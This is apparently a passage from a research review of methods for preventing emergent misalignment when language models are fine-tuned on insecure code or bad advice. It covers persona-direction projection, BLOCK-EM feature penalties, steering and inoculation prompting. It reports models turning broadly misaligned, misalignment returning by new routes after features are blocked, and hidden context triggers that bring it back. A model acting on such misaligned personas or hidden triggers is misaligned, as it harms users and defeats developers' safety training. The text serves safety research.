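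### Insecure code

Helena Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach as concept-ablation fine-tuning. They found candidate directions by comparing a model before and after misaligned fine-tuning, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). They interpreted the candidates, then trained the original model again with the unwanted ones projected out. Drake and Eberstadt report that, with the projection turned off for testing, this reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

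Whether the model keeps the intended skill depends on which directions are removed. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Casademunt's team found that removing the leading principal components without interpreting them also prevented misalignment, but destroyed the intended skill. Many of the largest changes during fine-tuning evidently serve the task. The team also found that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well as the projection, so the projection is mainly useful as a causal test, or when a developer can't change the data.

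Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with rank-32 adapters and projected out only their persona direction, at the later layers. Among answers in coherent prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they projected out a random direction instead. As a share of all 800 answers in each condition, the rates were 1.6% and 4.4%, or about 13 and 35 answers. Each condition had one training run, but the gap is too large to be sampling error alone.

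The model blocked from using the persona direction wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random-direction control, so it seems to have kept most of the narrow skill. But this test may not measure the skill well, because a similar one barely separated insecure-code models from secure-code ones under full fine-tuning. An ordinary rank-32 run scored about 28% in another experiment, so either the measures differ or removing any direction, even a random one, also removes much of the skill. The result is stronger evidence that the persona direction plays a causal role than that the direction can be cleanly separated from the skill.

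### Bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, projecting persona directions out of the activations prevented broad misalignment, but it also removed the narrow behavior of giving bad advice, whose in-domain score fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

The way the study found its directions may explain this. Before any fine-tuning, the study ran the model on the same answers twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The directions are those that best capture the difference in activations between the two runs. Bad medical advice is a kind of recklessness, so a model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to learn to give it. In the gating toy model, this would be like blocking $m$ as well as $c$.

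The study also computed the in-domain score from the judge's alignment ratings. Anything that makes a model better aligned everywhere lowers that score, so the lost skill and the prevented misalignment are not independent findings. The projection could also have damaged the model's ability to act as an assistant, because the persona directions overlap with an assistant direction at an average cosine of 0.565. Misalignment was still 0% when the projection excluded that overlap, which makes such damage less likely.

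Removing the directions works much better during training than afterward. In the study, projecting them out of an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36%. Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from a finished 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8% at the most effective layers. Removing a random direction had almost no effect in either experiment. The persona directions therefore seem important while misalignment is forming, but a finished model can also express misalignment without them.

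### BLOCK-EM and the return of misalignment

*BLOCK-EM* shows that training can teach a model to give bad advice while blocking most of the spread to other behavior, at least for a while. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to compare Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on incorrect financial advice. Among the features whose activity had changed most, they kept those that made the original model misaligned when steered in one direction and made the misaligned model safer when steered in the other. They ranked these features by the strength of both effects, excluding steering that made more than 10% of answers incoherent, and chose 20.

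They then trained the original model again with an added penalty on those features,

$$\lambda\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\lambda\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2.$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that misalignment strengthens, and $K^-$ contains those it weakens. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

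Without the penalty, 40% of answers on a separate set of test questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% at $\lambda=1{,}000$ and 2.8% at $\lambda=100{,}000$, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalizing the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when models were trained on other data. Averaged over six datasets, $\lambda=13{,}000$ reduced misalignment by 93%, while the in-domain rate fell by about 4% of its original value and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect.

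The method also preserved more of the trained behavior than a KL penalty did for the same reduction in misalignment. This is good evidence that a small set of features accounts for much of the broader misalignment that develops during one epoch of training, and that the model can learn to give bad financial advice without strengthening those features.

However, the misalignment returned with more training. After two epochs at $\lambda=3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned, not far below the 40% after one epoch without the penalty. The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features were still suppressed.

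The researchers tested whether misalignment returned because later layers had learned to work around the block. It still returned when they froze every layer after layer 20. When they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's for each new token, misalignment disappeared, even though the later layers kept their trained weights. The cause therefore lay at or before layer 20. A new search there found other features that could control misalignment, though their steering effect was about 60% of the original set's. Blocking 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment lower through the longer runs.

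Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem when they penalized changes along a single trait direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, training moved the trait into other directions.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the reuse hypothesis, in which the behavior spreads only because one existing direction is convenient. When that direction was blocked, continued training produced another broad solution instead of a narrow one. The gating toy behaves the same way if the block covers only part of $c$. For example, if the block removes 8 of the 9 units of squared length in the shared part, training reaches a solution with a leak of 0.5, so half of the behavior still spreads.

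It is less clear whether the new route uses a different mechanism or other features of the same persona. A persona could easily involve more than 20 features, in which case the block was incomplete from the start. The in-domain rate may also still have been rising during the second epoch. If it had stopped rising, the return of the broad behavior would be strong evidence that training favors broad generalization even after the model has learned the task.

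### Why steering away can backfire

Unlike projection, steering shifts the activations by the same amount whatever they already contain. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-7B away from the persona direction while they trained it on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three seeds, and by at least 23 points in each. Steering along random directions of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%. In the one seed tested at two steering strengths, misalignment was 37.8% at the weaker setting and 51.2% at the stronger one.

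The optimizer adjusts the weights to lower the loss with the steering in place, so it can offset what the steering takes away. Suppose the weights produce an amount $w$ of the persona, the steering adds $s$, and the loss is lowest when the total is $p^*$:

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}k(w+s-p^*)^2.$$

Training moves $w$ toward $p^*-s$. When the steering stops, the model is left with whatever its weights produce. With $p^*=2$, a steering strength of 3 and $w$ starting at zero, the results are:

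| During training | Persona produced by the trained weights |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 |
| Steering away ($s=-3$) | 5 |
| Steering toward ($s=3$) | −1 |
| Projection | 0 |

Projection doesn't cause this compensation because it sets the total to zero whatever $w$ is, which leaves no gradient along the direction.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude instead that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut for a covert task, such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the data is overtly harmful. However, they changed both the data and the intervention, using projection during training on code and steering during training on medical advice. The projection experiment on Qwen2.5-14B prevented misalignment from bad advice, which suggests that the type of intervention matters more than the type of data. That experiment used adapters and a larger model, so a direct comparison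 would need to test projection and steering on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

The reversal is also weaker evidence of reuse than it seems. Subtracting a large vector probably disturbs a model's ordinary predictions, and the model could learn to restore that vector during training even when the data are harmless. In the formula, a model with $p^*=0$ would still reach $w=3$ after steering away. The random-direction controls can't rule this out, because restoring a random direction wouldn't make a model misaligned. A better control would steer away from the persona while training on sound medical advice. If that also produced misalignment, the compensation would depend little on the harmful task.

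### Steering toward the trait

Chen's team used the opposite sign, in a method called preventative steering. They added the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterward. Because the steering already supplied the trait, the training data pushed the weights less toward producing it. In the formula, the weights end at −1 instead of 2.

Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model toward the persona while training it on insecure code, and misalignment was no higher than when they steered along a random direction. They infer that steering during training is not enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The formula predicts the same result for a simpler reason, because steering already supplies the persona and training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it.

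Preventative steering doesn't necessarily make legitimate tasks harder to learn. Kaczér and colleagues used it while training a model to answer questions in Faroese, with five runs at each steering strength. Accuracy rose from 42.5% at the weakest strength to 48.9% at the strongest. They don't know why, but suggest the steering may reduce overfitting. A model can still lose other safety behavior, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that the original work didn't test whether steered models still refused harmful requests.

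### Inoculation prompting

A developer can get a similar effect by changing the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait, then tested them without that prompt. In a simple example, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English during testing but still often used capitals.

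Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models kept the narrow behavior when tested without the prompt. For insecure code, a prompt describing subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

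Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model everywhere. Under the persona selection model, the prompt explains the bad answers, so they are no longer evidence about the assistant's usual character. A compatible explanation from the steering formula is that the prompt supplies some of the persona that the added vector would otherwise supply.

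Another of their experiments supports the idea that a prompt works through the behavior the model associates with it. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob." In later training on capitalized Spanish, that prompt was about as effective as a direct instruction to speak Spanish at preventing the Spanish habit from spreading. A matching prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice," worked less well, so the effect isn't fully reliable.

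Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation on the rank-32 adapters for which training on insecure code had produced broader misalignment. They added text presenting the code as a legitimate security exercise the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in the instruct model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Movement along the persona direction also fell close to zero, as the reuse hypothesis predicts.

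But the rate of insecure code also fell, from about 28% to 10%, so the prompt weakened the narrow behavior as well as its spread. The difference in wording may explain why Tan's models kept more of the narrow behavior. A prompt about malice explains the bad character implied by the data but not the coding errors, so the model still has to learn those. A prompt saying that the user asked for insecure code also explains the errors, so the model may learn to write them only on request. Training the same model separately with each prompt and comparing how often it writes insecure code on ordinary coding requests would test this explanation.

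Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about code security could bring back broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, although the prompt neither appeared in training nor asked for harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of misalignment after inoculation and warn that its triggers are hard to predict. Training may therefore have strengthened the persona even when the rate of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions is 0.0%.

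### Does reuse explain the effect of capacity?

These experiments make it likely that training reuses something the model already has. The strongest evidence comes from the 14-billion-parameter model, because the researchers determined the persona directions before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions during training prevented misalignment, and adding them to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing or adding random directions had neither effect. But misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, so broad misalignment doesn't depend on any single direction or small set of features.

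Reusing the persona doesn't by itself explain why a low-rank adapter would spread behavior more than full fine-tuning. A high-capacity model could reuse it just as readily, as seems to happen with bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation also requires that a low-rank adapter has no good alternative to reusing the persona, but they ran the projection only at rank 32.

Repeating the experiment on insecure code at ranks 1 and 64 would test this. If a rank-1 adapter relies on the persona because it lacks the capacity for a dedicated mechanism, projecting the direction out should remove much of its coding skill but little of a rank-64 adapter's. If both keep the skill equally well, the rank-1 adapter had enough capacity for a narrow solution, and something else led training to the broad one.
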